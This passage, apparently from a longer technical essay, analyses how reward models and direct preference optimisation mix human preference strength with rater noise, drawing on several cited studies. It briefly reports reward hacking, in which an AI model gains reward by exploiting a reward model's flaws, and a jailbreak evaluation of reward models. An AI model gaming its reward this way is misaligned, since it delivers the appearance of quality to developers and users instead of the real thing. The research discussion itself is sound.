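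The other restraint is generalisation. A neural network usually gives similar scores to similar responses, so it can't fit each label separately. If the network represents a hundred pairs in the same way, as a clean answer against one with a typo, and the clean answer wins 95 of them, the best common margin is again 2.94. The margin therefore reflects the choice rate across all the pairs that the network treats as alike. Dong and colleagues make this precise by averaging the pooled choice probability over all pairs that have the same internal representation.

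Differences between pairs thus become part of the decision noise. Suppose the network cannot distinguish typos from factual errors and the data contain equal numbers of each. The average choice rate is 77.5%, so the network assigns both flaws a margin of 1.24, below the 1.67 average of their separate margins. A network that learned to distinguish them would assign different margins from the same labels.

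Kaufmann and colleagues tested how much preference strength a Bradley–Terry model learns this way. They simulated items with 20 attributes, used a randomly generated neural network as the true utility function, and trained a smaller network on 50 comparisons with one label each. They then correlated the sizes of the true and fitted utility gaps, ignoring which item was ahead. Averaged over 100 trials, the correlation was 0.53 when choices followed a Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 when they came from a drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of how people accumulate evidence before choosing. With half the training data, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.33.

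In the most informative condition, the simulated rater had no noise and always chose the better item. Choice frequencies therefore carried no information about strength, but the correlation was still 0.53. The model can only have learned strength by finding one smooth function of the attributes that put all the pairs in the right order. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, the gap between A and C must be the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps.

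This is evidence that margins contain some information about strength, but with a correlation of 0.53, they account for only a little over a quarter of the variation in the true gaps. The simulation also made the task easier by using the same noise scale for every pair. The result concerns only relative strengths, because a correlation does not change when all the fitted gaps grow by the same factor.

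A reward model has less evidence to generalise from when raters never compare items across domains. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which raters compare poems with poems and code with code. Such data do not determine a poem's score relative to a program's. Margins within the two domains are finite and look comparable, but a margin of 1 between poems represents the same preference strength as a margin of 1 between programs only if people judge both with equal noise.

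### Pooling raters who disagree

Raters who want different things add a further complication. Suppose half the raters prefer A and the other half prefer B, with strengths measured in a unit common to both groups:

| Raters | Δu | σ | Share choosing A | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +2 | 4 | 62% | +0.50 |
| Second half | −1 | 0.5 | 12% | −2.00 |
| Everyone | +0.5 on average | | 37% | −0.53 |

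A reward model trained on everyone's choices gives A a margin of −0.53. People would still gain on average from getting A, because those who prefer it do so twice as strongly as the others prefer the alternative. The margin is negative because the choices of those who prefer A are eight times as noisy as the others' choices.

Unequal noise causes the reversal. If σ were 1 for everyone, 88% of the first half and 27% of the second would choose A. The pooled share would be 57% and the margin +0.30, which has the right sign but is smaller than the average strength of 0.5. It is smaller because the model averages probabilities, and the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so strengthening a rater's already strong preference barely changes the choice rate.

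*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that this flattening can give the margin the opposite sign from the average utility difference, even when everyone has the same noise. In its example, 70% of people prefer option 1 by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M units. The majority choose option 1 with probability 73%, so they alone contribute 0.7 × 73% = 51% to its choice rate, and its margin is positive whatever M is. With M = 10, option 1's average utility is 2.3 units below the alternative's.

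They also derive a general formula. Let each rater's utility be a weighted sum of features with a personal list of weights β, and let the differences in features between paired responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Standard training then recovers a list of weights proportional to

E[w(β) β]

where w(β) is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, and p is that rater's probability of choosing the first response. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a rater who is evenly torn and close to 0 for one who is nearly certain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies uncertain raters and, in the limit, ignores those who care most.

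A stronger preference lowers w(β) but also makes β longer. Under the paper's assumptions, the product of the two levels off instead of falling to zero, so the conclusion about the limit goes too far. If a rater's utility differences have a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, multiplying that rater's weights by 10 slightly less than doubles their influence, and multiplying them by 100 adds almost nothing more. Strong preferences therefore count roughly like votes, and the minority in the two-option example still has 30% of the votes.

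The paper also treats the raters whose choices vary little as the ones who care most, which holds only because it sets every rater's noise scale to 1.

The proposed remedy is to replace the Bradley–Terry loss with the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones. This is the objective of Manski's maximum score estimator, applied to a pool of raters, and the estimation error likewise shrinks with the cube root of the sample size. The method recovers the order of the average utilities if individual departures from the average are symmetric, so that for every rater who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always chooses the response with the higher average utility. Because the count is hard to optimise directly, the method uses a smooth approximation and sharpens it during training.

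A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to another, using 43,834 pairs of responses from a public dataset on the helpfulness of chatbots. A utility function was fitted to each persona's probabilities, and the average of these functions was treated as the truth. Standard training and the sign estimator were then applied to choices simulated from the personas. With 200,000 choices, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for standard training and 41° for the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from about 12% to 8%, even though the personas' utilities did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

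The improvement is substantial, but the "true" utilities also assume a noise scale of 1 for every persona, so they are averages of Δu/σ. In the table above, the two groups' strengths, +2 and −1, lie symmetrically around their average of +0.5, so the sign estimator would correctly favour A if the groups had equal noise. With the unequal noise in the table, only 37% choose A, and the sign estimator favours B, as standard training does.

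### One score for each of many responses

With only two responses, the model can match the pooled choice rate exactly. When raters compare many responses, a single score for each may not match the rate for every pair, so the fitted margins are a compromise across pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against all the others.

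The reason lies in the slope of the loss. Suppose each pair comes up equally often and the model can give every response its own score. Setting the slope with respect to r_A to zero gives

Σ_B F(r_A − r_B) = Σ_B P(A over B)

so the fitted scores reproduce each response's total rate of victory, though not its rate against any particular opponent. The left side increases with r_A, so a response with a higher total gets a higher score.

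For example, suppose raters choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 90%. A beats both B and C, but its win rates sum to 1.15, while B's sum to 1.35. The best-fitting scores are 0.96 for A, 1.25 for B and 0 for C. B therefore scores 0.29 higher than A, and the model predicts that B will win 57% of their comparisons, although it wins only 45%. Adding or removing responses like C can change which of A and B the model scores higher.

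When comparisons form a cycle, a reward model's scores can fail to show any of the raters' preferences. Dong and colleagues consider three responses where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. This can happen when three equally large groups of raters have different but perfectly consistent rankings. The log odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08, but the margins between three scores must add up to zero, so no set of scores can match them. All three responses have the same Borda count, so the model gives them equal scores. The resulting margins of zero look like indifference, even though every rater may have strict preferences among the responses.

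Whether such conflicts arise depends on how finely the network distinguishes responses. Dong and colleagues split the loss beyond the unavoidable minimum into the information lost when the network treats different responses as the same and the misfit that remains because no single set of scores can match the choice rates. A richer representation loses less information but can expose more cycles. They report that the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size on joke ratings and sushi rankings.

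That finding needs careful interpretation, because a richer representation cannot raise the best attainable loss if it keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, as their theory assumes. The network can still give equal scores to responses that the coarser one represents identically. An increase in the total loss would have to come from imperfect fitting, or from richer representations that lose some of the coarser ones' distinctions.

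Siththaranjan and colleagues also ask when the fitted order agrees with the order of average utilities. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or mood, "hidden context". The two orders agree if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response and small differences in utility affect the choice rate. This condition is close to Thurstone's Case V, which assumes equal dispersions.

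Without such an assumption, no method can guarantee even the right order from comparisons alone. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units on average, but only 20% of users choose the response that mentions it, so its margin is −1.39. If low-income students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would be worth −0.4 on average, but everyone would make the same choices. An algorithm given only the choices must produce the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

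Another form of their result is that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 doesn't change their percentiles, so when people choose consistently, each person counts equally however much they care. This protects the majority from a few people with extreme preferences, but it also hides the needs of the students who depend on the grant.

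Pooling can also combine different criteria. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful response in about half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

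| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's margins mix the two criteria in proportions that nobody chose. These proportions depend on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contains and how consistently raters applied each criterion. To address this, the paper proposes a model that outputs a spread as well as a score.

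### Giving each rater a noise scale

If some raters are careful and others careless, an analyst can give each rater k a separate noise scale and keep one set of scores for all:

P_k(A over B) = F((r_A − r_B)/σ_k)

Suppose one rater picks the better of two responses 90% of the time and a second rater picks it 75% of the time. Their log odds are 2.20 and 1.10, so the second rater is twice as noisy. As with Betancourt's simulated agents, this comparison gives only relative noise scales, and only if all the raters share the same utilities.

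Part of that assumption can be tested on another pair of responses. If the careful rater chooses one response 73% of the time, the noisier rater should choose it 62% of the time. If the noisier rater chose it 40% of the time instead, that would show that the two raters want different things. A result of 62% would be consistent with the noise model, but equally consistent with one rater caring half as much about everything.

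The analyst must also decide what form the noise takes. A rater who answers at random half the time, and otherwise chooses like the careful rater, would pick the better response on these two pairs 70% and 61% of the time. With only a few dozen labels per rater, those rates are hard to distinguish from the 75% and 62% of a rater with a large σ. The difference is easier to see on very obvious pairs, where the rater with a large σ approaches 100% and the one who answers at random half the time never exceeds 75%.

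### Raters who contradict themselves

Estimating a person's decision noise requires that person to judge the same or similar material more than once, and widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found two datasets that do, PRISM and PluriHarms. Both contain ratings from 0 to 100 instead of pairwise choices. Annotators rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers used a language model to find similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

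By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The two PRISM rates differ so much because annotators with many similar pairs, who dominate the overall count, were mostly consistent.

Some of the similar items differed in ways that could justify different ratings, so exact repeats give the clearest evidence. Among the inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 44 had an identical prompt and response, and their two ratings differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. These cases show how large the contradictions can be, but the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how often contradictions occur.

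Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", the survey-research term for answers from people with no opinion on the question. Another 14 were preferences constructed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Four looked like misunderstandings of the task, and one reflected a real but unsettled view. The researchers judged the causes from the content, and counted a case as a non-attitude when the content seemed to offer no basis for a preference. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

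PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

A random utility model can describe someone who picks A 75% of the time in varying contexts as having a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be defensible, but they object that the model describes people with no preference at all the same way. If those people choose at random, they pull the margin towards zero, as would people who judged both responses equally good. If they respond to the wording or the order of presentation, the reward model may learn to score those features.

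In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale may explain part of the correlation, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room for gaps of 15 points.

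If the association is real, it creates the same problem as the two groups who disagreed about A and B. Noise that is unrelated to taste and favours neither response pulls choice rates towards 50% but leaves the majority on the same side. When the noisier raters also have different preferences from the other raters, the noise affects which response wins. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is the pattern that standard noise models, even those with separate parameters for each annotator, are least equipped to handle.

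They did not train a reward model and leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve one. If inconsistent annotators are more permissive, removing them would make both the data less noisy and the reward model stricter.

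## Deciding whether preference strength matters for the use at hand

Reward margins mix preference strength with decision noise, which does more harm in some uses than others. The table sorts the main uses by what they need from the scores.

| Use | What the scores must get right | Effect of one unknown σ for all choices | Effect of a σ that varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | Order within the prompt | None | None if σ varies only by prompt |
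| Training with a KL penalty | Relative strengths across prompts | Developers can tune it away | Too much change on some prompts, too little on others |
| Choosing between a safe response and a risky one | Relative sizes of the possible gain and loss | None | Can reverse the decision |
| Adding up gains across people | Strengths in a unit that people share | Can change the ranking if people disagree | Can change the ranking |

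### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-N sampling, an AI model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 5 lead to the same pick as scores of 10, 11 and 300. Dividing all the scores for a prompt by that prompt's σ doesn't change the pick either.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this requirement order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ the fitted one, then any two responses must satisfy

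(r̂_1 − r̂_2)(r_1 − r_2) > 0

which means that the two differences have the same sign. A Bradley–Terry model aims at this, but it also tries to get the choice probabilities right, which is harder and which best-of-N sampling doesn't need. Sun and his co-authors therefore propose a simpler method. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without giving it the opposing response, and use the predicted log odds of winning as the score. These log odds depend on how often similar responses beat whatever they faced, so they don't estimate Δu/σ for any particular pair.

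The researchers compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups, using six language models and two public datasets. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of annotators, so the true scores were known. The researchers measured how much the true score rose when each method picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels grew from 5% to 38%, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

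So a score can be useful for picking responses without measuring preference strength well. The experiments don't show what happens when noise varies between pairs, because the simulated annotators in each set-up had the same noise scale for every pair. The paper's formal guarantee of order consistency applies only if the reward model agrees with more than 85% of the labels, which no model can be expected to do when over 15% of them are wrong at random.

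When noise varies from pair to pair, a fitted model can rank the options incorrectly even within one prompt. In the earlier example, raters chose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 90%. If each pair has its own σ, these choices are consistent with A having the highest utility and C the lowest, but the fitted model scores B highest. Sun and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a larger utility gap always makes a correct label more likely, regardless of the pair.

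### Training with a KL penalty

Training against a reward model with a KL penalty uses the size of the margins. For one prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the AI model gives response y before training, and π(y) the probability afterwards. Training tries to maximise

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the AI model has moved from its starting point. To find the best π, define

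π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)]

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*, the starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled.

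If the reward model has learned r = u/σ, the odds of giving response A instead of B after training are

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × e^(Δu/(σβ))

Only the product σβ appears in this formula. If noisier raters double σ and so halve every margin, a developer who also halves β gets the same AI model. The developer doesn't need to know σ to adjust for it, and can instead try several values of β and keep the one that works best.

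Tuning cannot correct for a σ that varies by prompt. Suppose one response is better than the other by 1 unit on each of two prompts, an AI model starts out giving each response half the time, and β is 0.5.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap, Δu | 1 | 1 |
| Noise scale, σ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Raters who choose the better response | 88% | 62% |
| Reward margin, Δu/σ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Better response after training | 98% | 73% |
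| Better response if the strengths were known | 88% | 88% |

The AI model changes too much on the first prompt and too little on the second. Raising β to 1 lowers the first prompt to 88% but also lowers the second to 62%. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the second to 88% but pushes the first above 99.9%.

The damage in this example is modest. Averaged over the two prompts, training raises expected utility by 0.36 instead of 0.38, about 6% less, and the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.36 instead of 0.33, about 9% more. The damage would be greater with a wider range of noise scales.

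### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the AI model on the comparisons themselves. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the derivation. It starts from the equation above for r(y) in terms of π*. Subtracting the reward of B from that of A cancels β log Z, so the Bradley–Terry model becomes

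P(A over B) = F(β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

Training adjusts π to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If π matches their choice rates, the difference in parentheses equals Δu/σ. Solving for the odds of A against B then gives the same formula as before, with σβ in the exponent. On the two prompts above, DPO would also end up at 98% and 73%. DPO has no reward scores, but its ratio of new to old probabilities mixes preference strength and noise in the same way.

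One modification gives each prompt its own noise level. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "1 + 1 = ?", where people agree on the answer, with a question about the best American city to live in, where they don't. One version of the method multiplies the difference inside F by a factor that is large when people agree about a prompt and small when they disagree. This factor acts as 1/σ, and in ordinary DPO it equals 1 for every prompt. With the correct factors in the example, 2 and 0.5, the better response would get 88% on both prompts.

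The correct factors are hard to find because choices don't reveal them. Chen and colleagues estimate them from the AI model's own output before preference training. They assume more disagreement when the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next words. But an AI model may be confident about a question that divides people, or have many ways to word an answer that everyone accepts. Adding the factor to existing methods raised the win rate of one Llama 3 model by nearly 2%. This is some evidence that the adjustment is useful, but it doesn't show that the factor measures rater noise.

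### Trade-offs between prompts

The derivation above treats each prompt separately, as if the AI model could change its answer to one without affecting the others. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving its answer to one can worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts rose.

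Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available AI model if it only has data on which response is better on each prompt. They imagine two models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one of them, which is worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling or style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two prompts out of three, but model A is far better overall. Two developers could agree about every pair of responses and still disagree about which prompts matter more.

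That proof assumes labels without noise, so it doesn't show whether choice frequencies could provide the missing weights. They could if σ were the same for every prompt, because the margins would then be proportional to the strengths. Whitfill and Slocum reply that almost everyone would reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies would be nearly equal even though the stakes differ.

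Another of their theorems shows exactly how much freedom there is. Suppose preferences between AI models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so that the value of an AI model is the sum of its expected rewards over prompts. Two reward functions r and r′ then rank all AI models in the same way if and only if

r′(x, y) = a r(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a. The added amount b can differ from prompt to prompt, but a cannot. Dividing the rewards by one σ is therefore harmless, and dividing them by a different σ for each prompt generally isn't.

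To estimate how much strength information could help, the two researchers ran a simulation using an existing reward model's scores as the true utilities. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B with DPO on which response was better, and another on the true utility gap between the responses. The second copy's average true reward was 50% higher, mainly because of pairs with large gaps. This is close to a best case for strength information, since the second copy received exact strengths. The first copy's labels had no noise, so they also lacked the information about strength that choice frequencies would carry under a constant σ.

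### How noise limits the gains from optimisation

Developers also want to know how hard they can push against a reward model before its errors outweigh the benefits. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how this depends on the number of comparisons, M, and on the permitted KL divergence, K. In their model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. Whatever the noise, the average gain in true reward is at most

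s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The square root and logarithm arise because the largest of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average when N is large. More comparisons let the developer select reliably from a larger pool, but with sharply diminishing returns.

They also prove that a suitable method can achieve a gain of at least

c s √(min{K, log(p√(2M))})

where c depends only on σ/s, the noise relative to the spread of rewards. This lower bound is the only place where noise matters, and its effect disappears as M and K grow. The proof takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once and ranks the responses by their share of wins. Each response meets so many opponents that most of the noise averages out. The construction needs only to find a response near the top, so it doesn't have to measure how much better that response is.

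The law measures gains in units of s, and comparisons alone can't show how much utility one unit of s represents.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the true rewards, and much smaller reward models learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gain in true reward followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for noiseless labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 when noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well. The pattern held for both best-of-N sampling and the e^(r/β) formula. The noisy labels all had the same σ, and Aouad and colleagues recorded each reward model's gain at the best strength of optimisation, which compensates for a common σ. The result is therefore reassuring about raters who are equally noisy on every prompt, but the experiments did not test noise that varies by prompt.

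### Decisions under risk

A chatbot that is unsure of the facts may have to choose between a cautious answer and a specific one. Suppose the specific answer is 1 unit better than the cautious one if right and 3 units worse if wrong. The specific answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above 75%, because at 75% the expected gain, 0.75 × 1, equals the expected loss, 0.25 × 3.

Now suppose raters compare each kind of specific answer with the cautious one. They find errors hard to spot, so σ is 3 when the specific answer is wrong and 1 when it is right. Both margins are then 1, and a system that relied on them would give the specific answer whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right. At 60%, this would lose an average of 0.6 units relative to the cautious answer. The scores put the three answers in the correct order, but the decision depends on the ratio of the gaps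 between them, which would have stayed at 3 to 1 if σ were the same in both comparisons.

### Sums over people

Adding up gains across people is more demanding, because even a σ that everyone shares can affect the result. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
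| Utility for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average win rate when σ = 1 | 54% | 51% | 45% |
| Average win rate when σ = 2 | 52% | 53% | 45% |

DPO ranks responses by their average win rate, so it prefers response 1 when σ is 1 and response 2 when σ is 2. Response 2 has the higher average utility in both cases, so here DPO picks the right response when the raters are noisier. This is because noise keeps choice rates near 50%, where the logistic curve is nearly straight and the rates track average preference strength better.

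Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey results on how bad the mistakes can get. They measure this by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case that fits the choices. With utilities between 0 and 1, the distortion of Bradley–Terry reward learning without a KL penalty grows at least as fast as 1/σ as σ becomes small. No method with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 1/(2σ). When σ is small, raters are very consistent, so their choices show which response they prefer but almost nothing about how much they prefer it.

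### What accuracy and calibration leave open

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the higher-scoring response won. Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, so it can't show whether their sizes are right.

Calibration is a stricter test. A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs for which it predicts 73%, raters choose the favoured response 73% of the time. But the true choice rates depend only on Δu/σ. In the two-prompt example, margins of 2 and 0.5 match the raters' choice rates exactly, although the two preferences are equally strong. Margins of 1 and 1 would represent the strengths correctly, but they predict 73% on both prompts, when the real rates are 88% and 62%. Both sets of margins have an accuracy of 75%, but the correct strengths have the worse average log loss (0.56 against 0.51), so a developer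 who selected reward models by how well they predict choices would reject the one that measured strength correctly.

More test data from the same raters would only confirm this result. Sun and colleagues note that the raters' ability and the diversity of the responses are "always coupled" in their effect on label quality, as noise and preference strength were for Mira and Tom.

### Whether strength exists apart from choice

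One objection is that choice data leave out nothing about preference strength, because preferring A strongly just means choosing it reliably. The psychologists whom Thurstone criticised similarly treated differences as equal if they were noticed equally often. On this view, if two accounts of Mira and Tom predict the same choices, they differ only in description. The 98% and 73% in the two-prompt example are then correct, because raters choose the better response more reliably on the first prompt.

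This view suits a developer whose goal is to produce responses that people will choose. Such a developer can even do without scores. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, looks for the AI model with the best worst-case chance of winning a comparison against any other:

max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

It works with choice probabilities at every step and can handle cycles by mixing the responses. When σ is small, its worst-case distortion is also close to the lowest possible, so someone who believes in preference strength but has only anonymous comparisons also has a reason to use it.

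The opposing view is that preference strength shows in other choices, such as what people would give up to get A instead of B, or what risks they would take. Almost everyone rejects both the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice, but most people would accept many spelling mistakes to avoid the dangerous advice. So the difference in strength is observable, but not in the comparisons developers usually collect.

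The example of the two AI models is a good reason to take this seriously. Model B wins on two prompts out of three, so a method that averages choice probabilities over prompts favours it. But someone choosing between the two models as a whole would pick model A. The prompt-by-prompt judgements and the overall judgement are both choices, so a defender of the first view has to say which counts. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for both kinds of judgement, using pairs of AI models that differed on three prompts. The separate comparisons were usually enough, since DPO trained on them selected the model that the labeller preferred overall in 83% of 401 cases. Adding the labellers' stated preference strengths raised the figure to 90%.

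Answers to questions about trade-offs and gambles are noisy too, and someone who turns down a gamble may dislike risk rather than care little about the prize. Using trade-offs to compare preference strength across people also requires a further assumption, such as that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

A developer who accepts the first view can keep using reward margins as they are, as long as the margins predict choices well. On the second view, the developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons before relying on margins across prompts, under risk or across people. Without such evidence, the developer can still test how much the answer matters by dividing the margins for one kind of prompt, such as factual questions, by a range of plausible factors, retraining, and checking whether the AI model behaves differently.

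## Adding ratings, thresholds or a common unit

An analyst cannot separate preference strength from decision noise using comparisons alone, so measuring the strength requires asking people other kinds of questions. Raters can say whether a response is good enough, how good it is, or how much better it is than another. They can also choose between options that include a sum of money or a chance of a bad outcome. These answers are noisy too, and each helps only if something, such as the meaning of "good" or the value of a dollar, stays constant across the people or prompts being compared.

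### Reward models with a mean and a spread

Some researchers have first tried to learn more from the comparisons themselves. Their reward models give each response a mean reward r and a spread s instead of a single score. If the rewards are normal and independent, response 1 beats response 2 with probability

P = Φ((r_1 − r_2)/√(s_1² + s_2²))

This is Case III of Thurstone's law, with a neural network estimating the mean and spread for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this kind of model so that responses raters disagree about would have a large spread.

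*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons don't determine r and s, but the proof concerns only the zero and the unit of the scale, which Thurstone also had to fix by convention. He could still recover relative spreads from four or more items, so the proof doesn't explain why the spreads in these reward models are hard to interpret.

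A better explanation is that raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the unit can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any choice probability. Many datasets also have just two responses per prompt, so a gap and two spreads must be estimated from one choice rate. A rate of 76% fits a gap of 1 with both spreads equal to 1, a gap of 2 with both equal to 2, or a gap of 1 with spreads of 1.41 and 0. The only link between prompts is the network's tendency to treat similar responses alike.

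Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a similar model on comparisons alone and pointed out that a spread means little by itself. A spread of 1 matters if other rewards are 1 unit away, but a spread of 10 hardly matters if they are 10,000 units away. They therefore measured uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, which doesn't change when all means and spreads grow in proportion. As they reversed more of the training labels, the overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell. The rise could have come from larger spreads or from closer means, so the test doesn't show that the model separated noise from strength.

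Even so, penalising responses with a high overlap delayed reward hacking (an AI model gaining reward by exploiting the reward model's flaws) from about 1,500 training steps to about 3,000.

### Utilities fitted to an AI model's own choices

The same equation can describe a language model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and fitted a mean and a spread to each of 500 outcomes. Any outcome could be paired with any other, so these data can reveal relative spreads better than comparisons within a prompt. However, after a random first round, the procedure mostly picks pairs with similar fitted means. Choices between such outcomes split close to 50:50 whatever their spreads, so these pairs help estimate the means but provide little information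 about the noise.

Larger models chose more decisively, and Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' preferences are more complete. Less noise would also make choices more decisive. The experimenter controls part of the noise through the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a language model's answers more or less random. For a fixed prompt with two possible answers, doubling the temperature halves the log odds. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the method to 144 scenarios, uses the default temperature of 1 and asks about each pair ten times. Ten answers can't reliably distinguish between strong preferences, since an option with a true choice rate of 85% would win all ten about a fifth of the time.

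*Utility Engineering* reports exchange rates between goods. The researchers fitted the utility of N units of each good as a ln N + b, then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The rate doesn't depend on σ, because equal utility implies a 50:50 choice at any noise level. But a high rate doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. If a were 0.2 for both countries and every spread were 1, a ten-to-one rate would mean choosing one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time.

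Another test of whether fitted utilities measure preference strength is whether they predict anything besides choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models competed to produce the best piece of work and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's fitted ranking. All 28 fits had predicted new choices with over 85% accuracy, yet the paper's title includes the phrase "utility-behavior gap". Such a gap could mean that the fitted differences don't measure how much an outcome matters to a model, or that the models were already producing their best work.

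### Two thresholds

Fang and colleagues add a different kind of data to the comparisons. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which they call anchors, for whether it passes a low quality threshold τ_1 and a higher one τ_2. In practice this amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. If a response's reward is normal with mean r and spread s, the share of raters who pass it at threshold k is

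q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s)

Let z_k = Φ⁻¹(q_k) be the matching point on the normal curve. Then

r − τ_1 = s z_1  and  r − τ_2 = s z_2

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates r, and substituting the result back into the first gives the mean:

s = (τ_2 − τ_1)/(z_1 − z_2)  and  r = τ_1 + s z_1

The distance between the thresholds is now the unit. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and two responses have these pass rates:

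| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
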